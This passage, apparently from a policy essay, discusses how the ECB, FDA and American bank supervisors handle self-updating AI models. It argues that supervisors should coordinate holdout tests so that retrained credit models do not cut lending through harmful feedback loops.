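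The ECB (2026) has more detailed expectations for models that change by themselves. Its guide to internal models covers the models that determine banks' capital requirements, and its section on machine learning excludes simpler methods such as logistic regression. The ECB expects a bank that uses a self-updating model to justify the choice, analyse how each update affects the model's outputs, and consider how it might affect the bank's decisions. It also expects the bank to prevent the system from making material changes automatically and to check whether a series of small changes adds up to a material one. A significant change in how the model ranks borrowers counts as material.

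These checks can interrupt the fourth link, because someone at the bank must review a large update before it takes effect. But a reviewer who compares the new estimates with recent defaults will find that they match. The guide does help with the records a proper test needs. The ECB considers it best practice to keep every version of a model and to be able to reproduce its decisions, and it expects banks to document each case in which staff overrule the model. The machine learning section does not mention holdout groups or other comparisons with borrowers the model did not affect.

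Medical regulators have gone furthest in planning for updates. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies for approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The impact assessment covers benefits, risks and how the maker will reduce the risks, according to FDA slides. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can carry out the changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

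The FDA aims to keep devices safe and effective, which is closer to patients' outcomes than accuracy is. But a maker may support an update mainly with evidence that the device predicts or detects something more accurately. A plan that allowed any update with a higher AUC would have allowed the radiotherapy model from the earlier example, even though patients lost a treatment that helped them. Also requiring the maker to compare patients' survival with that of a holdout group would have revealed the harm.

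Lenders could use such plans too. Before a slump, when it is not yet under pressure to cut lending, a bank could commit to refitting its credit model once a year, keeping 5% of cases as a holdout group, and asking its supervisor before the average risk estimate for any industry rises by more than half.

### Who should run the tests

The AI Act's provision on feedback loops and the FDA's plans place responsibility mainly on developers, while SR 26-2 makes each bank responsible for its own model risk. Banks are expected to validate models they buy, even though a vendor may not share the code, data or methods. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the American agencies for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially AI agents, themselves. The agencies said in April 2026 that they would soon ask for information on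 banks' use of AI, but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

Banks are in the best position to run experiments because they hold the records, set the terms of each loan and can decide at random which officers see a score. A supervisor that prescribed the same test or model for every bank might also make banks more alike, which could strengthen the feedback. But a bank has little reason to look for harm that falls on others, since it would pay for the test while the benefits of any change might go to its customers' suppliers or to rival banks. The German evidence also suggests caution about banks' own reports, since banks estimated lower default risks when the estimates affected their capital.

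Only a supervisor can see whether many banks are cutting credit to the same firms. SR 26-2 encourages banks to assess the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions, but each bank can do this only for the models it uses. A supervisor could pool the results of small tests. Ten banks with 4,200 borrowers in each group would together reach the 42,000 needed to detect the effect of one round of retraining. The supervisor could also ask banks to retrain at different times, to see whether defaults rise among customers of the banks that retrain first. Or it could run a simulation in which all the banks' models affect the same borrowers.

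Such tests also have limits. If eight banks dominate a market, comparing their retraining dates provides only eight cases. A bank that keeps its old model may also attract the weak firms that its rivals reject, which would make the old model look worse than it is. A supervisor whose main duty is to keep banks safe may welcome cuts in lending to weak firms, so data on borrowers' outcomes also need to go to an authority responsible for the whole financial system.

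The case for supervisors to take the lead is therefore strong, even though banks would have to do most of the work. Supervisors would need to arrange the holdout groups before a slump, because few banks would volunteer to leave credit lines open once defaults are rising.
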